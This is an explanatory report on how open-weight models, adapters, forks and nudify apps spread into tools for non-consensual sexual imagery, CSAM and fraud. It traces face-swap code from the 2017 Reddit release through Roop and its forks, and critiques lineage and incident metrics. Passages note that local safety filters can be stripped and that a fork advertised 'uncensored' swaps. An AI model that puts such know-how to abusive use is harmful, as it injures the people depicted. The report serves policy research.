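# How released generative models and code spread into misuse tools

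## What is released and how it becomes a misuse tool

A generative model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large collection of images, recordings or text and then produces new, similar material. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and let customers send requests. Others publish the model, or the code behind it, for anyone to download and change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 experts, lists clear benefits of open publication: wider access to research, versions for minority languages and the option of keeping sensitive data on one's own computer. But people who can download and change a model can also use it for purposes its developer forbade. The misuse discussed here falls mainly into three categories.

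Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, also include extorting money by threatening to make or share such images. If the person is a child, the image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), regardless of consent. In impersonation fraud, a criminal copies a voice or face to pass as someone the victim trusts.

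Fraud works only if the victim believes the fake. But Ding and Suresh (2025) point out in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that a sexual image can injure the person in it even when it carries a watermark or a "fake" label. A crude tool is therefore enough for sexual abuse, and one would expect such abuse to appear sooner after a release than fraud does.

### What a developer can publish

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes between access to the model, materials that help outsiders assess its risks, and materials that help them rebuild it. In practice, a developer chooses among five things to release and can combine them.

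| What the developer provides | What a recipient can do | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Learn the method and, with enough skill, data and computing power, rebuild it | The trained model |
| Code | Run the program or repeat the training | The trained model, if the weights stay private |
| Weights | Run the model and alter it without asking | Licence terms that are very hard to enforce |
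| Training data | Inspect what the model learned from, or train another model on it | No control over copies |
| Paid interface | Send requests and receive results | The model, the activity logs and the power to refuse |

The weights are the most important part of a release. Training a model means adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the output improves, and the weights are the file that holds the final numbers. Anyone who has that file can use the trained model without paying to train it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. "Open-weight" is a looser term than "open source". Llama models, for example, come with a restrictive licence and without the training code.

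A paid interface is at the other end. It may be a website, a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers. Staged release falls between the two, with the developer widening access in steps and running checks between them. For example, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four successively larger sizes over nine months in 2019.

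### How others copy and change a release

A host is a site that stores and distributes code or models. GitHub is the best-known host for code, while Hugging Face and Civitai distribute models. Anyone can fork a public project on GitHub, which means making their own copy that they control. A programmer who likes a face-swap program but finds its menus confusing can fork it and write better ones without the original owner's permission.

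The equivalent starting point for models is the base model, the released model that people modify. Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022, is the base model for many thousands of modified versions. People usually make these by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data. A law firm might fine-tune a general language model on contracts so that it drafts them better. This costs far less than the original training because the model can already write.

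Adapters further reduce the computing needed to customise a model. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes the standard technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base model's weights and trains only a small set of additional numbers. The software combines these numbers with the base model when it generates an image. Suppose one layer of the model is a grid *W* of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, a million in all. LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and uses *W* + *BA* in its place, where *B* is a grid of 1,000 by 8 and *A* is one of 8 by 1,000, so the training has to find only 16,000 numbers. The result is a small file that adapts the base model for a narrow purpose, such as producing images in a watercolour style or with one particular person's face.

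Hosts keep partial records of which models were derived from which. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation describes how uploaders can name the base model, and it distinguishes fine-tunes, adapters, merges of several models, and quantized versions (compressed copies that need less memory). The resulting family tree is called the release's lineage.

### Why nobody can recall a download

With a paid interface, the developer can change the model on its own servers, and every customer gets the new version with the next request. The developer can also monitor activity, limit the number of requests and close accounts. These controls don't make a hosted model safe by themselves. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, note that in late December 2025 people used the image-editing feature of Grok, xAI's closed model, to produce up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour.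 But xAI could still alter or withdraw the feature for everyone at once.

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run the model without contacting its developer. The developer cannot correct that copy, and releasing a safer version does not change it, so people who want the old behaviour can keep using the old file. A safety filter released with the weights has the same weakness, because it runs on the user's machine and the user can remove it.

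A developer can withdraw very little beyond its own copy of a release, but hosts can delete the copies they hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a significant barrier for casual misusers, though a determined person can still look for a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. For code, which copies survive depends partly on the host's rules. GitHub's *Forks* page explains that deleting a private project also deletes its private forks, but when an owner deletes a public project, the forks survive and an active one becomes the new head of the network.

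### From developer to user in five steps

Five kinds of actor usually stand between a release and a victim: a developer, a host, a modifier, a packager and a user. Kamachee and colleagues describe much the same supply chain for video models. Suppose a company called Larkfield has built an image model, Heron, for professional illustrators.

The developer contributes most of the tool's quality. Training a leading general-purpose model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An image model costs much less, but most of the people who later misuse one still could not afford to train it. The developer also chooses the training data, which determines whether the model can already produce sexual images or would need further training to do so. Larkfield trains Heron on pictures from the open web with little filtering. It publishes the weights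 with a content filter and a licence that forbids sexual images of real people.

The host extends Heron's reach by giving it a permanent page, a place in the search results and enough bandwidth for thousands of downloads. Most people who download the file in the first week are illustrators and students. Some are people Larkfield would have turned away as customers, and the company cannot tell the two groups apart.

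Modifiers then give the model a new purpose. One fine-tunes Heron on explicit images. Another makes an adapter of a television presenter from publicity photographs. Both upload their results to the host, where others can build on them, and a third person combines the two. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable model variants that depict identifiable people, 96% of them targeting women. They had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Making one can take as few as 20 images and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. Downloads are only a loose guide to harm, since one person may download many files and never use them, and not every variant is for sexual imagery. But they do show that modifiers' uploads reach many people who could not or would not make the variants themselves.

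Until this stage, using Heron takes some patience with software. The packager removes that barrier by putting a modified Heron behind a web page with an upload button and a price list. Ding and Suresh count nearly 200 such programs, commonly known as nudify apps, which let people without technical skill produce NCII within minutes. The number of possible offenders can therefore grow even if picture quality does not improve. Packagers also depend on businesses that never handle a model. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* maps 11 categories of technology, including search engines, app stores, advertising platforms and payment processors. Heron's name does not appear on the packager's site, and Larkfield earns nothing from the site.

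The user supplies the target. For example, a man who has never heard of Larkfield uploads a holiday photograph of a former colleague and sends the result to people she knows. Cases like his may now be the majority in some places. Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos from one board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, over 41 days in early 2026. They found that 55.8% depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. The comparison probably overstates the change. Earlier research included a site that allowed only celebrity targets, while the 4chan board has no such rule, and the automatic classifier that separated celebrities from everyone else was right on 88 of 100 test images. Even a much smaller shift would fit the path from released model to misuse tool, because famous women were the practical targets when each fake took skill and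 many pictures, and adapters and upload buttons removed both limits.

Real cases are often messier than Heron's. One person may modify, package and use a model, and a skilled user can skip the packager and work directly from the host's files. With Grok, the developer handled every step itself, from training the model to providing the upload button. There are also far fewer developers and hosts than users, which is why Kamachee and colleagues call developers and hosts the critical bottlenecks.

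### One measure of scale

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British hotline whose analysts look for child sexual abuse imagery online and work to remove it. The most quoted number in its *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’*, published on 16 January 2026, is a 26,362% rise in photo-realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025.

The 26,362% increase is correct (3,440 minus 13 is 3,427, or about 263.6 times 13), but it is so large mostly because analysts found only 13 videos in 2024. Had they found 26, the increase would have been about 13,131%, half as much, although the number of additional videos would have changed only from 3,427 to 3,414.

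A comparison within 2025 avoids the problem. In July of that year, the IWF's *Major increase in child sexual abuse videos made with AI* (2025) reported 1,300 videos so far, compared with 2 in the same period of 2024. That leaves roughly 2,140 for the rest of 2025, about two thirds more than in the first half. This is fast growth, and a far more useful figure than the IWF's "over 600 times" for the change from 2 to 1,300.

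The choice of what to count matters as much as the starting point:

| What the IWF counted | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI videos, 2024 to 2025 | 13 | 3,440 | +26,362% |
| Reports containing realistic AI imagery, 2024 to 2025 | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| AI images and videos together, 2024 to 2025 | about 7,040 (implied) | 8,029 | +14% |

The middle row comes from the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) and the last from the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), which also revised the 2025 video count slightly, to 3,443. Since almost all of the 2024 total was still images, the 14% rise implies that stills fell by about a third in 2025 while videos rose sharply. Stills increased again in 2026. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF counted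 6,310 AI images in the first half of the year, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

The raw video count is grave even without the percentage. The videos often include real and recognisable children, and 65% of them fell into Category A, the most severe class in UK law, compared with 43% of the non-AI criminal videos that the IWF saw that year. The count covers only what analysts found and isn't broken down by model, so it cannot show how many of the videos trace back to published model weights. The nearest evidence concerns a different kind of material. Cui and colleagues attributed 66.5% of the videos on the 4chan board to Wan, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

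Connecting this kind of harm to particular releases means asking how quickly each step towards misuse followed the last, and which decisions by developers and hosts changed what happened afterwards. It also means asking what the answers imply for the staged release of stronger models, whose weights will be just as hard to recall.

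## How the spread is traced and measured

To connect a harm to a release, researchers need to know which programs and models descend from that release and when each appeared. Hosts record some of this automatically, and uploaders declare some of it. For the rest, researchers have to compare the models directly.

### Family trees from the hosts' records

Code is easier to trace than models. When someone forks a project, GitHub records the link between the copy and the original, along with the account and the time. A researcher can list a project's forks, then the forks of those forks, and so on, to rebuild the tree with dates. But the link exists only if the person used GitHub's fork function. Someone who downloads the code and uploads it as a new project starts a separate tree, even if every line is identical.

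Hugging Face relies on uploaders to name the parent model from which theirs was made. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used the records of 1.86 million models on the site to link each declared parent to its children. One of the resulting trees begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. It had 18 direct children, of which 5 were fine-tunes and 13 were compressed copies. Only two of these had children of their own, but through them the family grew to 147 models in five generations. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most children of any model on the site.

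Trees like these are incomplete. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face had a parent model listed. Some of the others are originals, but a count of declared descendants will usually be too low. Hugging Face also began recording creation dates only on 2 March 2022 and gave every older model that date, so a lag calculated for an older model would be meaningless. Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, so its descendants have usable dates.

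Uploaders on Civitai tag each model with a base model chosen from a menu, such as "SD 1.5" for one version of Stable Diffusion. The tag shows the model's family but not the specific model it was made from, so a model fine-tuned from another user's explicit variant can carry the same tag as one made directly from the original release. Researchers can therefore count the variants of a release on Civitai, but they cannot reconstruct the order in which people built on each other's work from the tags alone.

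Measurements of spread also depend on what counts as a descendant. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a 2025 study of the model ecosystem, treats a model as derived only if it reuses another model's weights, so sharing a design or code is not enough. By that rule, a voice-cloning program that someone rebuilt from a published paper has no parent, although it might not exist without the paper. Evidence of such a link has to come from dates and the rebuilder's own acknowledgements.

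### Parentage from the weights

If nobody has declared a model's parent, it can often be identified from the weights. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only a little. Two models that different teams trained from scratch will have very different weights, even if the designs are the same.

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) turns this into a procedure. The method first measures the distance between the weights of every pair of models. Suppose Heron, the invented image model from Larkfield, is at distance 2 from variant A and 5 from variant B, while A and B are 3 apart. The shortest way to connect all three is to link Heron to A and A to B. Distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which model came first. To work out the order, the method uses kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains, which tends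 to shift in a consistent direction during fine-tuning. An algorithm then draws arrows from parent to child so that every model except the root has one parent and the total distance is as low as possible. The researchers rebuilt a graph of more than 500 models this way.

This requires the weights, and a company that sells access through a web page does not hand them over. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, tried to recover the tree for language models from the probabilities that each model assigns to given texts. Training on a set of texts makes a model rate those texts as more likely, and its children inherit most of the increase. For two models *f* and *m*, they calculate

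δ(*f* → *m*) = average of (log-likelihood under *m* − log-likelihood under *f*)

over test texts from one subject. Suppose the average for legal contracts is −2.0 under *f* and −1.4 under *m*. Then δ is +0.6, which suggests that *m* had extra training on contracts after it split from *f*. In the other direction δ is −0.6, so the measure shows which way the arrow points.

Ogawa and colleagues tested their method on 25 small trees of models and identified the right parent 74% of the time when they had the actual training texts. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time in a tree of seven models. The test conditions made the task easier, because the researchers knew the root of each tree and every subject used in training, no model was missing, and none was a merger of two parents. The method also needs a model's output probabilities, so it would not work on a nudify app, which returns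 only a picture.

### Licences lost between model and application

Licences often contain the developer's ban on harmful uses. Google's Gemma licence, for example, restricts sexually explicit uses. Laufer and colleagues could compare licences for 320,065 parent-child pairs, and 14.98% of them, or about 48,000, had different ones. When a child model did not keep its parent's Gemma licence, the replacement was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, two permissive licences with no such restriction.

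Licence terms are lost more often when a model becomes part of an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, gathered records of 1.6 million models and selected the 9,112 with more than 20 likes. They searched GitHub for Python files that mentioned these models and analysed the code to confirm that it loaded one. They then compared the licence files of the remaining 136,375 code repositories with the models' terms. Licences written for machine learning, which often restrict use, were kept in only 0.4% of cases. The researchers classified 35.5% of all model-to-application links as violations.

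That second figure depends heavily on which compatibility rules are used. The rate is 3.2% under the European Union's rules and 1.1% under those of an earlier academic study, because rules written for ordinary software barely cover bans on particular uses. A lawyer might also question whether a program that only downloads a model from Hugging Face has to repeat the model's licence. The 0.4% figure is more useful here because it doesn't depend on any theory of compatibility. It means that someone who reads an application's licence will almost never find the model developer's ban there. It doesn't mean that the application breaks the ban, and most of these programs probably have nothing to do with abuse.

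Even permissive licences require people to keep the copyright notice, which could help a researcher trace a model. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, followed 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application. In the permissively licensed chains where the model came with a proper notice, only 5.75% of applications preserved it. Both audits could still find the connection because the public code contained the model's name. If a packager keeps the code private, researchers lose that clue too.

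### Measuring speed

Once the tree has dates, three measures describe how quickly a release spread. Suppose Larkfield published Heron on 1 March, a hobbyist released a one-click installer on 15 April, someone used Heron to make a sexual fake of a colleague on 10 May, and another company published a comparable model on 1 September.

| Measure | From | To | Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag to easy use | Release | First version that works without programming skill | 45 days |
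| Lag to harm | Release | First documented harmful use | 70 days |
| Time to substitute | Release, or announcement if the developer withholds the model | Someone else makes a comparable capability downloadable | 184 days |

The lag to harm is the least certain of these. The first documented case is rarely the first case, so the true lag may be shorter than the measured one. The measured lag also depends on which date the researcher uses. If a newspaper reported the fake on 20 June and the researcher used that date, the lag would be 111 days.

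A lag marks only one point, whereas a cumulative fork curve shows how copying progressed from day to day. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, built such curves for Chinese and American open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3. They took every fork event from GitHub's logs, kept one per account and repository, and added up the total for each day after release:

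*F*(*t*) = number of different account-repository pairs with a fork by day *t*

Suppose Ana forks a model's main repository on day 1, deletes her copy, and forks the same repository again on day 3. She also forks the model's second repository on day 3, and Ben forks the main one on day 5. The curve is at 1 on day 1, 2 on day 3 and 3 on day 5. Ana's repeat fork doesn't add to the count, but she counts twice because she forked two repositories.

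Jin and colleagues also split the curves by country, but this part is much weaker. They assigned forks to China if the hour of the event was 17 or earlier and to the United States if it was later. GitHub's event logs use universal time, so the Chinese share covers 18 hours of the day, including the whole working day in Europe and the morning in New York. Their finding that adoption kept growing in China after it levelled off in the United States is therefore hard to trust. The method for the combined curve does not have this problem and would work equally well for a face-swap program.

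### Linking copies to harm

Fork curves measure copying, but not what people do with the copies. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to connect the availability of deepfake tools to recorded harm. They borrowed from epidemiology, where reported cases can rise because of more testing as well as more disease.

The researchers began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies largely on news reports. It contained 296 separate deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Since some recent incidents had probably not reached the database yet, they increased the counts for the last four months, by up to five times for the final month.

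Next they needed an estimate of how many people could make deepfakes. Nobody has a count of users, so they used GitHub stars, which are public bookmarks that an account can give to a project. They added up the stars of eight repositories, six for face-swapping and two for voice cloning. Older stars count for less, with a half-life of 24 months. Abraham and colleagues describe the rule in words, and the usual formula for it is

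*E*(*t*) = Σ *n*(*s*) × 0.5^((*t* − *s*)/24)

where *n*(*s*) is the number of stars the projects gained in month *s*, and the sum runs over all months up to the current month *t*. If the projects gained 10,000 stars in one month, those stars count as about 7,071 after 12 months, 5,000 after 24 and 2,500 after 48. If another 6,000 stars arrive in month 24, the total for that month is 11,000.

The third step was to calculate how many incidents one would expect each month. The model is a regression for count data:

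log(expected incidents) = *a* + *b*₁*t* + *b*₂*t*² + *b*₃*M* + log *E*

*M* is the volume of Google searches for "deepfake", used as a proxy for media attention, and the terms in *t* allow for a trend. Log *E* has no coefficient, which amounts to assuming that incidents double when exposure doubles. The researchers took the logarithm of actual incidents divided by expected incidents and called the result excess risk. A month with as many incidents as expected scores zero, and a month with 10 incidents instead of an expected 5 scores log 2, or about 0.69.

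Finally, Abraham and colleagues ran a changepoint algorithm, which divides a series into stretches with different averages. It penalizes each extra division so that small fluctuations don't produce new stretches. The algorithm found three stretches, in which excess risk averaged −0.05 standard deviations until June 2020, −0.83 from July 2020 to February 2022, and +0.43 for the 43 months from March 2022. They concluded that deepfake harm had moved permanently from a dormant state to an endemic one, and linked the change to the release of two easy-to-use face-swap programs, Roop and FaceFusion.

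### The March 2022 break came before Roop

Roop's repository dates from 28 May 2023. An August 2025 copy of its record, Ecosyste.ms' *s0md3v / roop*, is consistent with this, giving the project's age as about two years. FaceFusion is newer, so neither program can have caused a rise that began in March 2022. The paper's appendix describes Roop as the trigger of a viral explosion in 2023, which is plausible but is a different event from the 2022 rise.

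Changing the analysis does not rescue the explanation. Abraham and colleagues tried several versions, and in all of them the high stretch starts before Roop existed:

| Version of the analysis | Start of the high stretch | Months before Roop |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, 24-month half-life | March 2022 | 14 |
| Sensitivity check, 24-month half-life | September 2021 | 20 |
| Sensitivity check, 6- or 12-month half-life | February 2022 | 15 |
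| Series divided into five stretches | January 2023 | 4 |

The first two rows use the same half-life and still differ by six months, so the exact month is quite uncertain. The division into five stretches suggests that March 2022 looked like a turning point in the main analysis because the period before it was unusually low and the surge of 2023 raises the average of everything after it. In that division, the rest of 2022 belongs to a stretch with an average of −0.05, the same as in 2017 to 2020.

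The low period is uncertain. There were only 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month before March 2022, so at least 40 of those 60 months had none. Zero has no logarithm, so the calculation needs a small number in its place, and how low the quiet stretches appear depends on which number is used.

The star index has other problems. Abraham and colleagues rescaled it to run from 10 to 100, so the highest month is exactly ten times the lowest, however much the number of stars grew. The index also contains no image generator, so the spread of Stable Diffusion does not directly affect the estimate of exposure. And the estimate of excess risk can change while harm stays the same. If two incidents occur every month and the index halves because old stars count for less, the expected number of incidents also halves, other things equal, and excess risk rises.

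The reverse seems to have happened in 2025. From February to September the database had 13.2 incidents a month, the highest rate in the series, yet excess risk fell to +0.05 because the star index had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk per tool really fell. If it did, the claim of 43 months without recovery is wrong; otherwise, stars are a poor measure of use.

Reported deepfake incidents rose from about 0.3 a month before March 2022 to 6.5 a month afterwards, with most of the growth from 2023 onwards. Roop may have contributed from mid-2023, but this analysis cannot show how much.

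The same paper also gives a more basic reason for caution. The researchers tested their approach on driverless cars, for which California requires companies to report every collision. The correlation between the news-based incidents and the official collisions was only 0.12. When the researchers sorted the months of each series into phases of risk, the two series agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should interpret the data. That is reasonable, but deepfakes have no official register against which experts could check their interpretations.

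### A policy that seemed to work

The paper's most encouraging result has similar problems. TikTok updated its deepfake policy in August 2020. Abraham and colleagues found that excess risk was 1.78 standard deviations lower in the three months after the update than in the three months before, a statistically significant drop (*p* = 0.002 after correction for multiple tests). They infer that rules can reduce deepfake harm when a platform enforces them, but that broad laws and international declarations have not.

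The test adds little support for the inference, though the inference may still be right. At about 0.3 incidents a month, a three-month window contains roughly one incident, so one more or one fewer news story could change the result substantially. The policy applied only to TikTok, but the incidents were not limited to that platform. The changepoint algorithm also places the start of the low stretch in July 2020, a month before the policy.

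The same test gives a rise of 1.77 standard deviations after Facebook launched its Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition to build better detection software, in December 2019. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the challenge may have led to more adversarial discovery, but a simpler explanation is that a series with so few incidents often jumps by this much. Roop's date does not bear directly on the TikTok result, but it shows how easily one can match a jump in this series to an event that did not cause it.

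### What the records miss

No method counts private copies, because the host has no record of what happens to a model after it is downloaded. Horwitz and colleagues point out that companies and research laboratories also hold many more models than the public sites do. Public trees therefore show only the minimum number of models derived from a release.

Deletions also distort the measurements. Laufer and colleagues used a snapshot of Hugging Face, so models removed before it was taken are missing, and models derived from them may appear to have no parent. The star index has the same weakness because it covers the eight leading repositories as of December 2025, which excludes any project that had disappeared by then. GitHub's event logs are less affected because they keep the record of a fork after its owner deletes it, but they don't show which copies still exist.

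Star counts don't measure how many people use a program. Starring a program takes one click, and many people who do so never run it, while others download it without an account. Some stars are also fake. *Weaponizing the Commons* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade in stars that makes projects look more popular than they are, sometimes to lure people into fraud or into installing malicious software. Fork counts don't measure use either, since a single fork could run a website with thousands of customers. By August 2025 Roop had 30,054 stars and 6,814 forks, but the number of people who had used it to swap a face can't be worked out from these figures.

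None of these records separates abusers from legitimate users. A steep curve after a release is good evidence that people copied it quickly, but estimating the share who meant harm requires other sources, such as police cases, victim reports and studies of the places where abusers share their work.

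## How face-swap code spread by forking

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Reddit user, "deepfakes". According to Journalism Design's *Deepfakes Chronologie*, he opened a forum on the site on 2 November 2017 to share sexual videos in which he had replaced a performer's face with a celebrity's. He then gave away the program he had used. Six years later, its successors could swap in a face using a single photograph of it, and one could do so live on a webcam.

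| Date | Release | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2017 | Copy of the Reddit code on GitHub | Starting point |
| 19 December 2017 | faceswap | 4 days |
| 8 January 2018 | FakeApp, usable without programming | 24 days |
| June 2018 | DeepFaceLab | About 6 months |
| 28 May 2023 | Roop, which needs one photograph | About 5 years 5 months |
| 8 June 2023 | An early fork of Roop | 11 days after Roop |
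| 11 August 2023 | That fork already has an installer | 75 days after Roop |
| 17 August 2023 | FaceFusion | 81 days after Roop |
| 24 September 2023 | Deep-Live-Cam, which swaps faces live | 119 days after Roop |

Most of these dates are the days on which someone created a repository, and the program inside may not have worked properly until later.

### From Reddit to FakeApp in under a month

The copy from 15 December includes a message from the original author, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *deepfakes_faceswap*. He called the code "embarrassingly simple" and did not think it worth keeping secret. His download contained the source code, his training images and a trained model.

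The lag to harm is negative in this case because the author had been posting sexual fakes for 43 days before the GitHub copy appeared. He was already using the code for abuse when he released it. Since that was the program's purpose, no check between development and release would have caught the misuse.

Other people used his code to build faceswap, the repository that lasted. Star History's *deepfakes/faceswap* shows it as GitHub's top trending Python project on 3 February 2018, 46 days after its creation. It had 13,333 forks by March 2025, according to RepositoryStats' *deepfakes / faceswap*.

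FakeApp came from yet another person. According to its announcement, quoted in Reason, users could complete the whole process without installing Python or reading code. VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies*, by the reporter who first covered the subject, dates the app to mid-January, a week later than the chronology does. On either date, it took about a month or less for face-swapping to become easy.

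FakeApp still needed a collection of pictures and a long training run. Its maker told Motherboard, VICE's technology site, that he wanted people to pick a video, download a ready-made network for a particular face and press one button. The Next Web (2018) reported his plan on 25 January 2018. A one-click program arrived five years and four months later, and it did not need a ready-made network for each face.

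### From thousands of photographs to one

The early programs learned two faces at a time. Oberoi (2018), in *Exploring DeepFakes*, used the television hosts Jimmy Fallon and John Oliver as his example. The program has an encoder, a network that compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and two decoders, which turn such lists back into pictures. The encoder *E* is shared. One decoder, *D*₁, trains only on Fallon and the other, *D*₂, only on Oliver, until both rebuild their pictures well:

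*D*₁(*E*(Fallon)) ≈ Fallon  and  *D*₂(*E*(Oliver)) ≈ Oliver

Since the encoder has to serve both decoders, it learns to describe what the two faces have in common, such as the angle of the head or how far the mouth is open. Each decoder learns what one man looks like. The swap consists of using the wrong decoder:

*D*₂(*E*(Fallon)) = Oliver's face with Fallon's expression

The trained decoders can generate only these two people's faces, so each new target requires new pictures and another training run. In *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024), Han, Li and colleagues found guides that recommended 3,000 to 15,000 images of a single target, far more than exist for most private people.

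The newer programs replace this training with two networks that somebody has already trained on many people. The first is a face-recognition network, *R*, which turns a photograph into a list of numbers describing whose face it is. The second, *G*, redraws the face in a video frame to match that list while keeping the pose, expression and lighting:

new frame = *G*(old frame, *R*(photograph))

Neither network has to learn anything about the new target, so one photograph is enough.

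*SimSwap*, an academic project presented at a multimedia conference in 2020, offered swaps between arbitrary faces with "one single trained model" and published its code. The technique was therefore available for more than two years before Roop made it popular. InsightFace, a developer of face-recognition software, describes its InSwapper models in similar terms and calls the approach its own breakthrough.

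The change also made the release of weights more important than the release of code. In 2017 the code mattered most because every user trained their own weights. Roop's code is mostly a convenient way to run weights that InsightFace had trained and published. A programmer could have rewritten Roop without much trouble, but others took much longer to replace InsightFace's model.

### Roop after its maintainer stopped

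Roop began as a hobby project. Its main selling point, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *Roop*, was "No dataset, no training." By 1 June 2023, four days after the repository appeared, its developers had added a check meant to stop the program from working on nude images.

The early fork in the table followed on 8 June. According to Ecosyste.ms, by the end of 2024 the fork's page advertised "uncensored" deepfakes with an easy interface, and 562 people had forked the project. The 11-day lag covers only the time to the fork itself, because the record doesn't show when the word "uncensored" first appeared. Roop's instructions warned that installation was not for beginners, so the fork's installer is the better marker of easy use. The fork's changelog mentions an installer on 11 August, which puts that lag at 75 days or less.

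While the maintainer was on a break that summer, a developer with write access added what the maintainer later called a "problematic video" to the project's documentation, where it went unnoticed for two weeks. The maintainer called this a complete breach of trust and stopped development, saying they had neither the time nor the interest to oversee software "with such ethical issues". This account survives in a copy of *Roop* on Hugging Face and in a GitHub fork. The original project's notice was later shortened to mention only a lack of interest and time.

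People kept forking Roop after its development ended. It had 6,742 forks on 10 May 2025, almost nine months after the last change to its code, and Ecosyste.ms counted 72 more by August. That is fewer than one a day, compared with an average of more than nine a day over the project's first two years. By then, most of the interest had moved to Roop's successors.

GitHub's fork count misses the two most important offshoots of Roop. GitHub does not record FaceFusion as a fork of anything, according to Ecosyste.ms. Yet Roop's page listed two people whom users could sponsor, and one of them, Henry Ruhs, created FaceFusion, according to his Product Hunt profile. The evidence linking later live programs to Roop is copied text. The disclaimer from Roop's extension for Stable Diffusion reappears nearly word for word in a live face-swap repository that Ecosyste.ms indexed in November 2024.

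FaceFusion had 3,500 forks by May 2025. Deep-Live-Cam, which uses the same InsightFace library as Roop, had 14,329 forks in November 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms. That was more than faceswap had gained in nearly nine years.

### What InsightFace held back

InsightFace published only its smallest swapping model, InSwapper-128. It produces a face of 128 by 128 pixels, which looks soft when it fills much of a modern video frame. On the model's page, InsightFace refers people who want sharper results to its paid product, Picsi.Ai, and says it no longer maintains the open version. The company advertises closed models of "significantly higher fidelity". It released live face-swapping apps for iOS in August 2025 and for macOS that November, all built on a 512-pixel model (*inswapper-512-live*, 2025). A face from that model has 16 times as many pixels as one from InSwapper-128.

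InsightFace appears to have kept its stronger model private for commercial reasons. It sells licences and access to the better models, and it doesn't present the decision as a safety measure anywhere on its pages. The case is still useful for studying staged release, because a developer published a weaker model, kept a stronger one and left others to catch up.

Open-source developers partly caught up with InsightFace. On 28 October 2024, an outside programmer opened a project to reproduce InsightFace's swapper, including training code and weights, according to RepositoryStats. The early Roop fork added the reconstruction on 30 December, with output at 128 and 256 pixels. That was 19 months after Roop's release, and longer still after the release of InSwapper-128, which was already public when Roop came out. Training did not need much hardware, as the project's page mentions a single mid-range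 gaming graphics card.

But one day after adding the substitute, the fork's developer made InsightFace's model the default again, and a 512-pixel version was still on the reconstruction's to-do list. FaceFusion published its own 256-pixel models around June 2025, as its *models-3.3.0* shows. In 2026, InsightFace still described its higher-accuracy models as proprietary.

The company kept its own best weights restricted, which seems to have delayed close copies by well over a year. How much this limited users is less clear, because other swapping models existed and the Roop fork could also pass InSwapper's small output through separate programs that sharpen and enlarge faces. These programs don't recover the detail that a better swapper would have produced, but the results are probably good enough for many purposes. A developer who withholds a sharper model has to consider what people can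 already get by combining the weaker one with other tools.

InsightFace's licence had a smaller effect. InsightFace's *Enterprise Face & Person AI* allows free use of the code for any purpose but limits the trained models to non-commercial academic research. RunDiffusion, a commercial service that runs image software for its customers, stopped supplying InSwapper-128 because of the licence, but then explained where customers should put the file if they uploaded it themselves.

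### Evidence that abusers used this code

Deeptrace, a company in Amsterdam that built deepfake detectors, carried out the first large audit of deepfakes in 2019. IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* reports that most amateur deepfakes were made with code from eight GitHub repositories, all versions of the original Reddit program. Of the deepfake videos Deeptrace found online, 96% were pornographic, and every pornographic one depicted a woman. The number of videos doubled between December 2018 and July 2019.

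This is good evidence about the code's ancestry, but weaker evidence about any particular repository. Deeptrace counted programs and videos separately and did not trace individual videos to the software that made them. It also largely skipped the dark web and sites outside the English-speaking West. Even so, if nearly all the available amateur tools descended from one release, most amateur videos were probably made with code from that release.

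Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics researcher, told IEEE Spectrum that his laboratory never published its code because it was too dangerous. Withholding that code could do little about a face-swap program that was already public.

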